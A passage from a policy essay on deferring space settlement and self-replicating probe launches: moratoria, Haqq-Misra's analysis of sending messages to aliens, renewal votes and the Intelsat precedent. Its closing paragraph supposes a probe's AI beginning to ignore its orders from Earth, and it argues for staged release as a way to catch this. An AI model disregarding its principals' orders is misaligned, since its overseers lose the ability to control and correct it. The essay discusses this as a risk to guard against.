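The first half of this argument has little force against deferring settlement launches. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and a ban on one class of launches is that sort of restraint. One reply to him suggests that nobody can hold back a technology that promises people large personal benefits soon, such as a treatment for ageing, but that it may be possible to delay one that is very expensive and offers little personal benefit. Probes to other stars fit the second description fairly well, at least until a government starts to think of the stars as territory, but profitable factories on the Moon do not.

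Hanson's point about vetoes applies fully to deferral. Once deferral was in place, officials, inspectors and satellite company staff would build careers around it, and states without rockets would have good reason to keep their rivals from launching. Another reply cites campaigns against building near people's homes as evidence of how strongly people already prefer the status quo.

Because the three tests concern only AI, they partly answer Ćirković's objection that some problem on Earth will always remain. But AI keeps changing, so a cautious government could always say that the newest system has not been tested enough. To prevent this, the rule would have to set the three tests before the deferral began and require a larger majority to tighten them than to apply them.

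Some questions may have no answer that research could supply. Astronomers have argued for years over whether to send deliberate radio messages to possible alien civilisations, and some have called for a moratorium until people understand the risk. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending messages as

U = *p* × *M* − *C*

where *p* is the chance that aliens detect us, *M* is the average value of how they respond and *C* is the cost of transmitting. The dispute is over whether *M* is positive or negative. Haqq-Misra argues that no research can settle it short of actually finding aliens. A moratorium that waits for better information is therefore a ban until someone detects them, and even then people would have to debate whether to lift it.

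Haqq-Misra tries to prove this mathematically, using Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general method can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. But his proof shows only that such a method could tell whether a procedure for judging the risk would ever reach a verdict. To prove the risk question unanswerable, he would have to show the reverse, that a method for answering it would also solve Turing's problem. The simpler argument still holds without the proof, because telescopes reveal little about the intentions of aliens that nobody has found.

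Alignment is a better subject for a moratorium, since people can build AI systems on Earth, test them and learn from the results. Other reasons for waiting are more like the case of the alien messages. For example, nobody can find out whether settlers will keep a treaty across 100 light-years until some settlers live that far away. Jordan Stone's ban would last until people were certain that they could govern a whole galaxy, and research on Earth could probably never provide that certainty. If a deferral is meant to end, its end has to depend on evidence that people can collect before anyone leaves.

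Haqq-Misra's list of policies also includes the reverse of the moratorium, which he calls preliminary neutrality. People would keep sending messages into space until somebody detects aliens, then stop so that the world could discuss what to do. This policy suits messages because few people expect an answer soon, but it would work badly for fast self-replicating probes, since the first sign of trouble might come after the launch.

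### Expiry dates and renewal votes

Forethought's essay suggests making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless lawmakers renew them. MacAskill thinks rules on space resources are especially suited to this because nobody yet knows what they should be. He cites a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson got the number from mortality tables, which showed that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years.

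Whether a deferral continues or lapses by default decides which side has a veto. Suppose ten launching states belong to a deferral, and a decision takes seven votes. If the deferral lasts until they vote to end it, any four members can keep it going indefinitely, but if it lapses unless they vote to renew it, any four can end it. With a simple majority, an odd number of members and everyone voting, neither side has a veto, so the default makes no difference.

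Ending a restriction too early is worse than keeping it too long for fast probes, but the reverse is true for a Mars settlement that might protect people. The renewal rules could therefore differ. Both kinds of restriction could lapse every five or ten years unless renewed by vote, with a large majority required to renew limits on industry in the solar system and only a simple majority to renew limits on fast self-replicating probes.

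A fixed final date would be dangerous. In the last period before it, a state has no future restraint to protect, so the state that trusts its probe would launch. Its rival would expect this and launch one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every period before that. A renewal date avoids the problem if members are likely enough to renew. In the earlier example, a state that gives the next period a weight of 0.95 will wait as long as it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 42%, because 0.95 × 0.42 is about 0.4.

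Calendar dates also work badly if AI compresses decades of progress into a few years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. This would track the speed of events better, but governments would need a reliable count of everyone's computing, which would require much of the inspection that the deferral is meant to give them time to set up.

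The best precedent for a temporary agreement is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent version began in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. MacAskill reports that the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. The interim agreements were replaced because they set a date for new talks. Congress also meant its 1980 seabed programme to be interim, but tied its end to a treaty that the United States never joined.

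Intelsat gave its members working satellites, whereas states that agreed to a deferral would mostly be giving something up. They would find it easier to wait if the agreement also reserved each of them a share of what lies beyond the solar system, so that none lost a claim by arriving later.

What states build during the wait affects how safely it can end. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario, criticises a version of the plan that freezes AI but lets chip factories keep growing, because the race would restart much faster if the deal broke down. Similarly, after 20 years of cheaper rockets and better lunar robots, ending a deferral could set off a rush in which everyone launches within months. Limits on stocks of self-replicating machinery would reduce that danger but would also slow ordinary industry in space.

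Members could avoid a single rush by lifting the restriction in stages. They might first allow slow probes that can copy themselves and still take orders from Earth, then faster ones, and only later probes that nobody could recall or overtake. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against the world, and so prefers reflecting during expansion to reflecting before it. The first stage would provide some of that checking. If a slow probe's AI began to ignore its orders on the way to Alpha Centauri, people on Earth would have decades to send something faster after it. Members would also have good reason to vote against the next stage.
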